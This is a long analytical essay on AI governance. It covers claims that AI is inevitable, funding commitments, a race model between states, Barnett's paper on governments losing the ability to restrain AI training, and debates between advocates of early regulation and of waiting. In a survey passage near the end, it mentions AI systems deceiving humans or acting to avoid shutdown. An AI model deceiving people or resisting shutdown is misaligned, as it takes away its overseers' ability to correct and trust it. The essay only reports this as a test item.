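Barkett compared two essays published within weeks of each other in late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is about a tenth as long as Amodei's, and the two men run competing companies. Yet both essays present AGI as the next stage of human history and imply that companies like theirs are indispensable to it. Barkett thinks the similarity comes at least partly from the position of leading AI companies, whoever runs them. A simpler explanation is that both men wanted to reassure investors and regulators, which Barkett considers incomplete but not wrong. Barkett acknowledges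 that analysing the essays cannot show whether they persuaded anyone. Spending is better evidence that people are acting on such promises.

Belsunces Gonçalves lists a $10 billion partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI in January 2023, an OpenAI funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, and Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project that President Trump endorsed. Growth may start as a hope that executives offer investors, but once they sign contracts on this scale, the company usually has to grow quickly to pay its suppliers.

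Such commitments can start closing the structural window before the first data centre opens. Depending on the terms, a company may be able to cancel an order for chips that haven't been made yet by paying a fee. Cancelling gets harder as suppliers act on the order. A chipmaker expands a factory, a utility builds a power station, and banks lend to both because they expect the AI company to pay. If a government then halts the training of larger models, all of them lose money, so they have a reason to lobby against the halt.

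The governance window closes further once the data centre is finished. Suppose one costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and would bring in $2 billion a year. A safety law that cut its income to $1.2 billion a year would leave $200 million after running costs, so the owner would need fifty years to recover the construction cost. Nobody would build the data centre if the law were already in place, but an owner who had already built it would keep it running, because closing it would give up the $200 million a year without recovering the $10 billion.

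Governments could still require safety tests before a model's release. The commitments affect how much computing there will be more than what companies may do with it, since the same computers can train a new model, run an old one or work on weather forecasts. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, so part of the pressure to continue goes away unless companies keep buying. But a government might hesitate to impose even a rule it could enforce if it feared that an AI company's failure would damage the wider economy.

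### When belief in a race is self-fulfilling

Believing that a race is under way can also start one. For example, two states might each have to decide whether to race towards more advanced AI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the state making the choice.

| Its choice | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
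| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both states would be better off if both restrained, but a state that restrains alone gets nothing. Let *p* be the probability one state assigns to the other restraining. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be greater than two-thirds.

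Suppose each government thinks the other is 80% likely to restrain. Restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both hold back. Then each government hears in a series of speeches that its rival is probably racing already, and lowers its estimate to 50%. Restraint is now worth 2 and racing 2.5, so both race. The technology has not changed, but each government will see the other racing and conclude that the speeches were right.

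This only works if racing alone is not too rewarding. If a lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*. Restraint would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever each state believes about the other, and the speeches make no difference.

How sure each state must be that the other will show restraint therefore depends on the reward for racing alone. If that reward is 3.5, each must be more than 80% sure for restraint to be the better choice. If it is 4, restraint is not the better choice even when each is certain that the other will show it.

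Inevitability claims can push states towards a race by making a rival seem determined to race, which lowers *p*, or by making the prize for coming first seem enormous. Vinge's argument about competition relied on the size of the prize. If he was right, trust would not be enough, and governments would have to change the rewards. For example, an agreement that penalised a lone racer by 2 would cut the racer's reward from 5 to 3, and trust would matter again. If he was wrong, two governments that believed him could still end up in an unnecessary race.

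Real governments can also watch each other and change course, so they may be able to recover from a false alarm. It would help if they could tell a rival's precautions from its preparations to race.

### Whether successful promises were just good forecasts

The main objection to this theory is that promises cannot make an unworkable technology work. Moore expected charge-coupled memories to succeed, and Intel had a new one nearly ready for production, but radiation ruined them. Even Brown and Michael, who think expectations matter a great deal, write that the past is full of failed futures. Brown describes how the drug company Novartis suddenly withdrew its funding from Imutran, a British firm working on animal organ transplants, after poor results in animal studies.

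Successful promises might also just have been good forecasts. Promoters tend to back technologies that already look likely to work, so promises and success would often go together even if the promises had no effect. For example, Moore had already seen Fairchild's next chip when he drew his trend line.

However, insiders don't always forecast well. Moore recalls a panel of industry executives in New York in 1964. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that in about ten years the industry would produce 750 million logic gates (basic building blocks of computers) a year. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on a single silicon wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. If all three had been right, the whole industry would have needed only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. Moore thought Haggerty was perceptive and Knowles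 ridiculous, but the industry eventually achieved what Knowles predicted, and Haggerty's figure proved far too low.

When many people make predictions, somebody is likely to look wise later. Brown and Michael add that people often misremember what they expected so that it fits what happened. This makes past forecasts look better than they were. It also makes promises look more powerful, because people forget the ones that were not fulfilled.

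Moore's failed prediction about wafer size does not show whether his prediction about components came true because companies organised themselves around it. In 1975 he wrote that silicon wafers would probably keep growing as they had, which implied wafers 57 inches across by 2000. When he looked back in 2006, the industry was using wafers of about 12 inches. The wafer prediction may have failed because companies did not organise themselves around it, or because very large silicon crystals are hard to grow.

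Defenders of the theory can accept that physical laws determine which technologies are possible. They need only claim that expectations affect which of the possible ones get funded, and how soon. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* takes roughly this view, arguing that the limits of materials and the pronouncements of individuals both affect how fast chips improve. A promise can also be both a good forecast and a cause of what it predicts. Moore's forecast, unlike a weather forecast, could affect the outcome because the people who made the chips read it.

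Promises about AI therefore probably affect when it arrives and in what form more than whether anyone could build it. Some of the rapid progress that people cite as proof that AI is unstoppable may be happening because investors already believed it was. If investors stopped believing it, progress would probably slow, although engineers would keep what they had learned.

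## The cases for regulating early and for waiting

People who agree that governments can still influence AI disagree about when they should try. Some fear that governments will lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. Others think that any rules written now would be guesses, and that a bad guess could do more harm than a delay. The Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to change while its effects are unknown, partly supports both views. Still others would mostly leave AI developers alone and prepare hospitals, power grids and public agencies for the harm AI might do.

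### Fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments that later wanted to restrain AI would still be able to. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped write a proposed international agreement against building superintelligence too early, so he clearly favors restraint. But the paper argues only that governments should keep the ability to restrain AI.

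The option he has in mind is demanding. Governments would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. Owners would move every large group of AI chips into monitored data centres. States would track new chips, restrict research that undermined the limit, and let rivals check that they were complying. People could keep using existing models.

Barnett focuses on training because it is much easier to police than how models are used. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model.

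He lists fifteen pathways by which governments could lose this option, and grades each by how hard it would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | | Existing chips spread too widely; too many factories make new ones | States cannot trust the monitoring |
| Keeping training limits effective | Algorithms keep improving; new kinds of AI need far less training | Developers train across many small sites; research restrictions fail | |
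| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run without people | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; world power shifts or war breaks out | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

Algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse because nobody can make researchers forget a better method. It reduces the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, and the estimates that Barnett cites range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, researchers would need about six years to get that down to 100 chips at the slow rate, or about twenty months at the fast rate. Six years may be long enough to negotiate a treaty, but twenty months is short even for passing an ordinary law.

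Chips are easier to track, at least for now. A few factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. However, the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. Barnett worries about the absolute number of untracked chips rather than their share of the total, because governments might track 95% of all chips and still miss enough for a dangerous training run.

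He thinks governments lose much of their control as soon as a company finishes training a dangerous model, even if it keeps the model private. The weights of the top open models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. He also counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help people build a more harmful one, so a company could close part of the governance window by training a model that has never hurt anybody.

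Dependence on AI has a slower effect. As businesses, armies and households come to rely on AI, the immediate drawbacks of restraint become more obvious, and voters may object to them. Barnett adds that job losses or attacks could instead turn the public in favor of restraint. His plan also avoids part of this problem because a hospital that depends on today's model could keep it, so the people with most to lose would be those counting on the next one.

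Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict before training a model what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early, since a clear warning may come too late. But this uncertainty alone doesn't make action urgent now, because it would have supported acting early ten years ago and might still support it ten years from now. The case for urgency has to rest on the trends he describes, such as the spread of chips and the race to automate AI research.

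He recommends five kinds of preparation:

- Governments should find out where AI chips are and require new ones to report their location.
- They should use export controls to keep chipmaking in few places.
- They should pay for research on monitoring chips.
- They should make AI companies report what their models can do, and protect employees who expose problems.
- The United States and China should start sharing information, such as the locations of their major data centres.

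Barnett says these measures would impose "relatively small costs today", but gives no figure. That is believable for company reports and diplomacy, but less obviously true of his proposal to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips, which would make them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. Renting might save a university laboratory money, or it might make a long experiment too expensive.

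Barnett's paper is also about losing one kind of control, the ability to limit training. If chips spread too widely for such a limit to work, governments could still make companies pay for harm their models cause, or test models before public agencies buy them. Barnett would probably answer that these rules give too little assurance when one failure could be catastrophic.

### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a much milder call for early action. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers. Axios' *Top economists' AI warning* (2026) reported that two days later the list of signatories was approaching 2,000 names and ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right.

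The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They mention large-scale job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects now and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

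Korinek, an economist on leave at Anthropic, argued for acting quickly because AI may give societies only a few years to adapt, whereas steam, electricity and computers each gave them decades. He concluded that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

The statement does not mention bans, licences or limits on training. Axios attributed the broad agreement to the statement being short and vague. The economics writer Noah Smith refused to sign because of that vagueness, explaining in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* that he would be endorsing policies nobody had yet described. The signatures are good evidence that many economists take AI seriously, but they offer little guidance on which law to choose.

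John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected on X that the signatories wanted policymakers to steer AI "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine.

### The case for waiting

Cochrane favors waiting, even though he said on the Cato Institute podcast *AI Must We Act Now* that he hoped AI would be one of the defining technologies of the age. He objected that the economists who signed had skipped their own discipline's test for regulation. Under that test, someone who wants a new rule should first identify a market failure, meaning a reason why buyers and sellers acting freely produce a bad result. They should then show that the rule would fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail too.

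He thought governments could react to AI's effects on jobs "in real time". American unemployment was 4.1%, and he saw no effect of AI in the overall employment figures. Earlier inventions had also put some people out of work or lowered their wages, but employment grew as goods got cheaper and new industries appeared.

He took the same view of physical danger. In an earlier essay, quoted in the blog post *Cochrane's Law*, he wrote that "there has always been time to learn" from looms, cars and aircraft. He doubted that a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for a Boeing 737 without killing the aircraft industry. Reason's *AI, Society, and Democracy* shows that he was partly answering the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had warned that disrupting complicated societies can have unforeseen consequences.

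Early rules may also protect the companies that help to write them. Cochrane pointed out that a company might spend $100 billion on a model that is out of date within months, and would want to keep out competitors that could copy its ideas cheaply. A licence costing $10 million would be 0.01% of that spending, but 20% of the budget of a start-up with $50 million. Legislators can reduce this effect by exempting small developers, provided that large developers do not draft the exemption.

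Cochrane's argument about censorship is harder to answer with an exemption. He expected an official who had to approve a chatbot to quickly ask it who won the 2020 election, and a Chinese official to ask about Tiananmen Square. This is a good reason to worry about regulators who approve a model's answers, but a weak argument against a rule that makes companies report where their chips are.

The benefits that rules prevent are also easy to overlook, since nobody can name the patient whom an undeveloped drug would have saved. Cochrane's examples were genetically modified food in Europe and nuclear power, both of which he thought vague fears had held back for a generation. But these examples are hard to reconcile with his claim that it is too late to stop AI and that America cannot slow it down in China. If fear held back two valuable technologies for decades, restraint is possible, at least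 in the places that choose it, and he has to argue instead that it would be a mistake.

His case is strongest for harms that build up gradually and that governments can repair. A government that notices job losses a year late can still pay for retraining. After a deadly air crash, investigators can still improve the next aircraft. But a later rule could not recall a released model that helps people make weapons. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, similarly argues that many of AI's possible risks have not appeared yet but could appear quickly.

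Smith thinks doing nothing about AI may be right for the economy, but he calls AI a very severe security threat and wants governments to act on that. On the economy, he argues that inventors cannot tell in advance whether a general-purpose technology will replace workers or help them. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists, but their hiring and pay then rose.

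### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also oppose drastic intervention, but they do not ask governments to wait. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject technological determinism. They expect AI to change the economy profoundly over decades, because companies must turn new methods into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must change how they work.

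For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits of electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained much more once they had redesigned their buildings around production lines. A survey found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but that it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are now old, but giving people a tool is still much quicker than reorganising their work around it.

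Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

If AI does most of its good and harm when people use it, governments can influence it at many points after a laboratory has built it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They would fund research on how criminals use AI, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report harmful incidents, and help defenders find weaknesses in their software. They call many of these policies "no regret" because the policies would help however AI turned out.

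They also think rules can speed up adoption, which Cochrane tends to overlook. When American regulators set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly.

They reject *nonproliferation*, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that restricting it would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so a flaw in one model could expose thousands of products at once. They would cautiously encourage open models instead, though they admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course. Governments can change subsidies and procurement rules, but they cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, which is why Barnett puts the release of a dangerous model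 among the mistakes that are almost impossible to reverse.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, clarified the thesis that AI is a normal technology and changed it on some points. It said the thesis did not depend on AI progress slowing down. It accepted that the thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. But it argued that the field was nowhere close to that, and that better design could not remove obstacles outside the AI system.

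In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI was really a normal technology. He accepted the economic argument for that view but did not share its proponents' confidence about safety. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, made clear that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse. A criminal can use AI against a hospital immediately, even if the hospital may take years to adopt it.

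They still favored resilience, though they acknowledged that governments have been bad at building it. Protecting schools, hospitals and power grids takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, which makes restriction tempting even where it works less well.

Narayanan told a conference in July 2026 that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern (*What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan 2026). By November the authors were setting up an organisation, STABL, to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They said slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time, but criticised people who treat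 preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

### How fast options disappear and how much waiting teaches

Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy while Barnett is right about the governance window. AI might take thirty years to change how factories and hospitals work, but governments could lose the ability to limit training in two years. Slow adoption gives governments more time to write rules for employers, but no extra time to stop someone from publishing a model's weights.

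Much therefore depends on recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects it within two to ten years, and argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the resulting models would invalidate most arguments about what AI cannot do. Kapoor and colleagues say that AI has progressed rapidly on research tasks with answers that are easy to check. In the team's first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The team plans to repeat the tests with better models, which is sensible because a rejection in 2026 is weak evidence of what AI will be able to do in 2028.

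Waiting helps only if governments learn something from it. Cochrane can point to monthly employment figures, but economists read them differently. Smith finds that employment among young Americans is about the same as before ChatGPT. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a tracker by Brynjolfsson and the payroll company ADP that follows 4.6 million workers. It shows employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI falling by more than 4% a year, even though the wider labour market looks calm. The results also depend on how exposure is defined. The economist Torsten Slok compared five measures of exposure and found that they differed most on the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

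Governments may learn little by waiting unless they also collect better evidence. Barnett, Narayanan and Kapoor want AI companies to disclose more, and "We Must Act Now" calls for more research. Cochrane thinks economists already write too many papers about AI. He may be right, and in any case more papers by outsiders cannot replace the information companies have about their unreleased models.

Even good reporting might not give enough warning for Barnett's purposes. He notes that test scores are hard to translate into a level of risk, so a government could receive every score on time and still not know which ones were cause for alarm.

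### Whether rules can be undone and whether restraint could work

Narayanan and Kapoor cite encryption as a warning about early rules. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to decrypt private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

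The episode also shows that governments can withdraw a bad rule about software, which nobody can do with a published model. That difference favours acting early against permanent harms, but repealing a rule does not give people back what they lost while it was in force. Cochrane would add that companies protected by a rule will fight to keep it. Legislators could give early rules an expiry date, so that supporters would have to make the case for them again.

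Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a restriction on AI could stay modest. Inspectors can control nuclear weapons partly because making them requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent and that rivals can match the leading models within months. A government that tried to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually researchers' travel.

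Barnett thinks advanced chips are a bottleneck because so few factories make them. Chips matter most for training the next generation of models, which he wants to stop everyone from doing. They matter much less for keeping existing abilities scarce, because a finished model needs few of them to run. His plan would also bind China, unlike restrictions on American companies alone. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust, though he thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept anything similar for AI today. Cochrane would not want them to accept it, because he values competition between countries, which stops any one of them from shutting down a technology to protect old ways of doing things.

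Barnett's own figures support part of the objection. If algorithms keep improving at close to the faster rate, a limit on computing power will soon stop working unless governments lower it repeatedly and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Tracking chips now might be cheap and would preserve the option of restraining AI later, but Barnett accepts that restraining it for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research itself.

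## Do inevitability claims narrow what legislators consider?

Inevitability claims would mostly keep legislators from discussing a policy at all, because everyone assumes it is hopeless, rather than lead them to study it and vote it down.

The effect is hard to measure because nobody votes on a bill that was never written. Researchers have therefore studied what politicians and their advisers say about AI. They have found plenty of shared language, but much less evidence that it changed any law.

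### Six Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach analysed six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. The witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony on subjects including licensing, journalism and election deepfakes. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, marked passages of one to six lines, and grouped the passages into themes.

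Industry witnesses repeatedly said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was unavoidable, and that American companies had to lead it so that it would reflect American values. Leach quotes Democratic senators repeating all three claims.

She also thinks the senators dropped the industry's own caveats. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but admitted that its current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, included curing cancer in a list of "enormously productive uses". But in his next sentence he called such uses "potentially productive" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*), which weakens the example.

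Leach's count of the witnesses is also unreliable. The paper says that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but elsewhere it says that 21 people testified, and its appendix lists 21 names. By the appendix's labels, eight came purely from the technology industry, three came partly from it, and two had formerly worked in it. The industry's share was therefore 38% counting only the first group and 62% counting all three. These are large shares, but they hardly support Leach's statement that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the industry.

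She gives representative quotations for each theme but no totals, so a reader cannot tell how often witnesses called AI inevitable or how often anyone disagreed.

### The genie and the gold rush

William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, told the third hearing in September 2023 that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He said that anyone could send AI software across the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first hearing four months earlier, saying "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". It was probably a common way of talking about AI that year.

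At the second hearing, in July, Blumenthal mentioned the experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's gonna happen." He compared AI to a gold rush.

Both men wanted more regulation than these lines suggest. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2025), shows that Dally accepted licensing for AI services in high-risk fields. "We can regulate deployment and use," he said, according to PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*. He was steering senators away from rules on how companies develop AI. He added that no nation or company "controls a chokepoint to AI development". NVIDIA had a commercial interest in that claim, since it would lose sales if governments treated its chips as a chokepoint.

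Blumenthal complained that the gold rush had no rules and very few law enforcers, and he wanted "a cop on the AI beat". In the same hearing he called AI "an inexorable flow of development", then proposed licences for companies doing high-risk work, independent testing, and a new agency with real powers. By September he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had turned these ideas into a framework for a bill. On the day Dally said the genie was out of the bottle, Blumenthal warned against letting "this horse get out of the barn", so he evidently thought the structural window was still open.

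He had support from the industry. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, backed an independent agency and licences for advanced models. Altman had already proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most powerful systems, as Cheddar reported from the first hearing.

Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to think that no law would slow AI or "meaningfully shape" its development. The claim about shaping AI is hard to reconcile with his licensing plan, but the claim about slowing it is better supported. He dismissed a pause in one sentence, in the middle of a remark about training American workers, and did not ask how one might work. He predicted only that a pause would not happen, without saying that it would fail if tried. As chair of a subcommittee on AI, he had some influence over whether Congress considered a pause, so predicting that none would happen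 helped to prevent one.

The witnesses may have narrowed the discussion too. Two of the three that day, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Hawley asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do right away. Russell wanted an agency and a power to take dangerous systems off the market, and Bengio wanted heavy spending on safety, but neither asked for a pause. This would be the kind of narrowing that Leach describes if they thought it was futile to ask senators for a pause, but not if they thought the measures they proposed were more useful.

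Blumenthal also claimed that regulation was inevitable. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," he said in September 2023, adding that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Congress did not pass his framework that year, so his claim was not enough to produce a law.

### Four national strategies

Governments elsewhere talk about AI in similar terms. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared fourteen policy documents published between 2017 and 2021 from China, the United States, France and Germany. They read each document closely, grouped its main themes, and worked out how those themes formed an argument.

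The four governments made similar arguments that AI was a historic revolution, that other countries were racing to master it, and that a country that held back would therefore end up poorer and weaker. Germany's high-tech strategy warned that in digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". The US Department of Defense predicted that failing to adopt AI would leave the country with obsolete weapons, weaker alliances and a lower standard of living.

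After presenting AI as inevitable, the governments described the future as uncertain and said national leaders needed to shape it. Bareis and Katzenbach find this somewhat inconsistent, because leaders have little to decide if AI is an unstoppable force. The two claims are compatible if the governments meant only that AI would arrive and people would adopt it, and thought its uses were still undecided.

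Four governments that believed AI was inevitable had very different plans for using it. Germany concentrated on manufacturing and ethical principles, and France on health and the environment. The Trump administration wanted to remove barriers to industry, while China wanted to monitor society and keep order. If the same belief can accompany all four plans, it does not determine how a government will regulate AI.

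Inevitability claims may still explain why some questions are missing from national AI strategies. Bareis and Katzenbach quote Julia Powles's complaint that people always try to fix AI systems and never consider using "a different system or no system at all". Her worry is reasonable, but national AI strategies are a poor place to test it, because a government that publishes one has usually already decided that it wants AI.

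Bareis and Katzenbach also suggest that these plans could become harder to abandon as governments commit money and stake their reputations on them. This would be a promise–requirement cycle involving ministers rather than engineers. The documents Bareis and Katzenbach studied are too early to show whether this happened.

### Rival predictions about AI's dangers

People who disagree about AI's risks may also narrow the options, each in their own way. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examined one manifesto from each of three camps.

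The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Peter Barnett works, expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments create an international "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* presents markets and technology as the only way to prosperity, and regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants the communities that AI affects to have power over it, and considers refusing to build something a valid choice. Oldenburg and Papyshev think DAIR also treats the future as largely fixed, because it expects AI to deepen inequality unless those communities resist.

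They conclude that each camp presents its own remedy as the only way to change an otherwise settled future, and that other remedies then drop out of the discussion. A legislator who listened only to MIRI might spend all her time on treaties and none on biased hiring software, while one who listened only to Andreessen would look for rules to repeal.

Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in existing rules. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories, which presumes that officials can recognise the risks in advance. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, which presumes that models trained with more computing power are more dangerous. Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather have regulators watch how systems behave in use and reclassify them as they learn more.

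This argument applies the idea of determinism too broadly. A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will kill him without antibiotics is not a fatalist. MIRI and DAIR both warn about what will happen if nobody acts, which is a reason to act. MIRI's remedy is also close to the one that Blumenthal thought would never happen, so legislators who listened to MIRI as well as to NVIDIA would have more options to consider. The computing threshold is weak evidence too, since officials may have chosen it only because computing is easy to measure.

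Oldenburg and Papyshev mention lobbying and the media as possible routes by which such ideas reach policymakers. They do not claim to know how this happens, and suggest that researchers interview the people involved.

### Regulation as an obstacle to innovation

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, argues that claims of inevitability now accompany attacks on regulation as harmful to innovation. It recalls that in 2023 AI companies insisted they were worried about safety and wanted rules, but their support weakened when California legislators wrote some.

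California's SB 1047 would have made the largest AI companies document and review their most advanced models. Much of the industry fought it. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company said it was not certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that they feared the bill would harm California's "innovation economy", and he vetoed it in 2024. In 2025, President Trump replaced Biden's order with one against "barriers" to American AI, and the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on liability for AI.

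Taken literally, the claim that nothing can stop AI contradicts the claim that a California paperwork requirement would stop it. Leach noticed the same contradiction in the Senate hearings, where industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that strict rules would stall it. The two claims are consistent only in David Sacks's narrower version, that a country with strict rules will lose its lead.

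In that form, the fear of losing matters more than the belief in inevitability. The eight members of Congress were worried about California's economy, and they could have had the same worry about a technology they thought governments could easily stop.

Altman's record also suggests that belief in inevitability does not decide people's views on regulation. He called the coming future "unstoppable" in 2021, two years before he asked the Senate for a licensing agency. At a May 2025 hearing about beating China, he stressed that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI (Fortune, 2025). He apparently thought AI was coming the whole time, so that belief cannot explain why he became less supportive of regulation. A friendlier government and the much larger sums at stake are more likely reasons.

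Lobbying could explain much of the rest. AI Now describes "immense pressure" on Newsom before his veto, and Leach acknowledges in a footnote that lobbying and corporate funding of academic research also affect AI policy. A company's lobbyists can give a senator both a phrase and a reason to vote its way, so the phrase and the vote would occur together even if the phrase persuaded nobody. Senators may also have believed AI was unstoppable before any witness testified. Blumenthal helped choose the direction of the hearings, and a chair who already has a view can invite people who share it.

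### Whether people who expect AI oppose rules

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a group that AI is coming whatever anyone does, then ask everyone whether they support a pause, a licensing law and a liability law. If inevitability claims narrow people's choices, support for the pause should fall most, because a liability law is still useful after a technology has arrived. No published experiment appears to have tested this on legislators or anyone else.

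The closest experiment to a test of inevitability claims is about AI's effects on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about those effects. The positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. This suggests that a short message can change which policies people support. But the positive messages were about benefits rather than inevitability, and a legislator who hears from lobbyists, experts and voters for months may be harder to persuade than an online survey respondent.

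Surveys show that many people expect advanced AI and still want to restrain it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and published the letter that Bengio and Russell signed. Three-quarters of respondents thought that companies would develop AI as capable as human experts. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. These figures imply that at least about 40% of respondents both expected expert-level AI and wanted a pause.

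The firm also tested people on what AI could already do.

| Knowledge of AI | Expect expert-level AI | Expect superhuman AI | Say possible loss of control is a good reason not to build superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86% | 77% | 77% |
| Moderate | 74% | 66% | 66% |
| Low | 59% | 54% | 52% |

The people who scored highest were the most likely to expect advanced AI and the most worried about it, and they were more likely to support strong regulation. However, the test may have produced part of this pattern. It counted it as correct to say that AI could already deceive humans or act to avoid being shut down, so people who were already alarmed about AI would tend to score well.

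Among respondents who described themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge, an unusually high share (46%) supported unrestricted development. But this group was slightly less likely than average to expect expert-level AI. If believing that AI is coming made people give up on rules, the group would probably have been more likely than average to expect it.

None of this settles the question, because people can expect advanced AI without believing that nobody could prevent it. Someone might expect it because she thinks politicians won't act, and still want them to act.

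The public also seems able to accept that regulation might harm innovation and still support it. The University of Maryland's research centre CISSM (2025) found that Americans were receptive to this argument, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) found much less enthusiasm for deregulation among citizens of six countries than among governments. If inevitability claims do narrow the options, they may mainly influence officials. Lobbyists also mainly influence officials, so the gap between citizens and governments does not help show whether inevitability claims or lobbying narrows the options.

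### The 99–1 vote and the data centre bans

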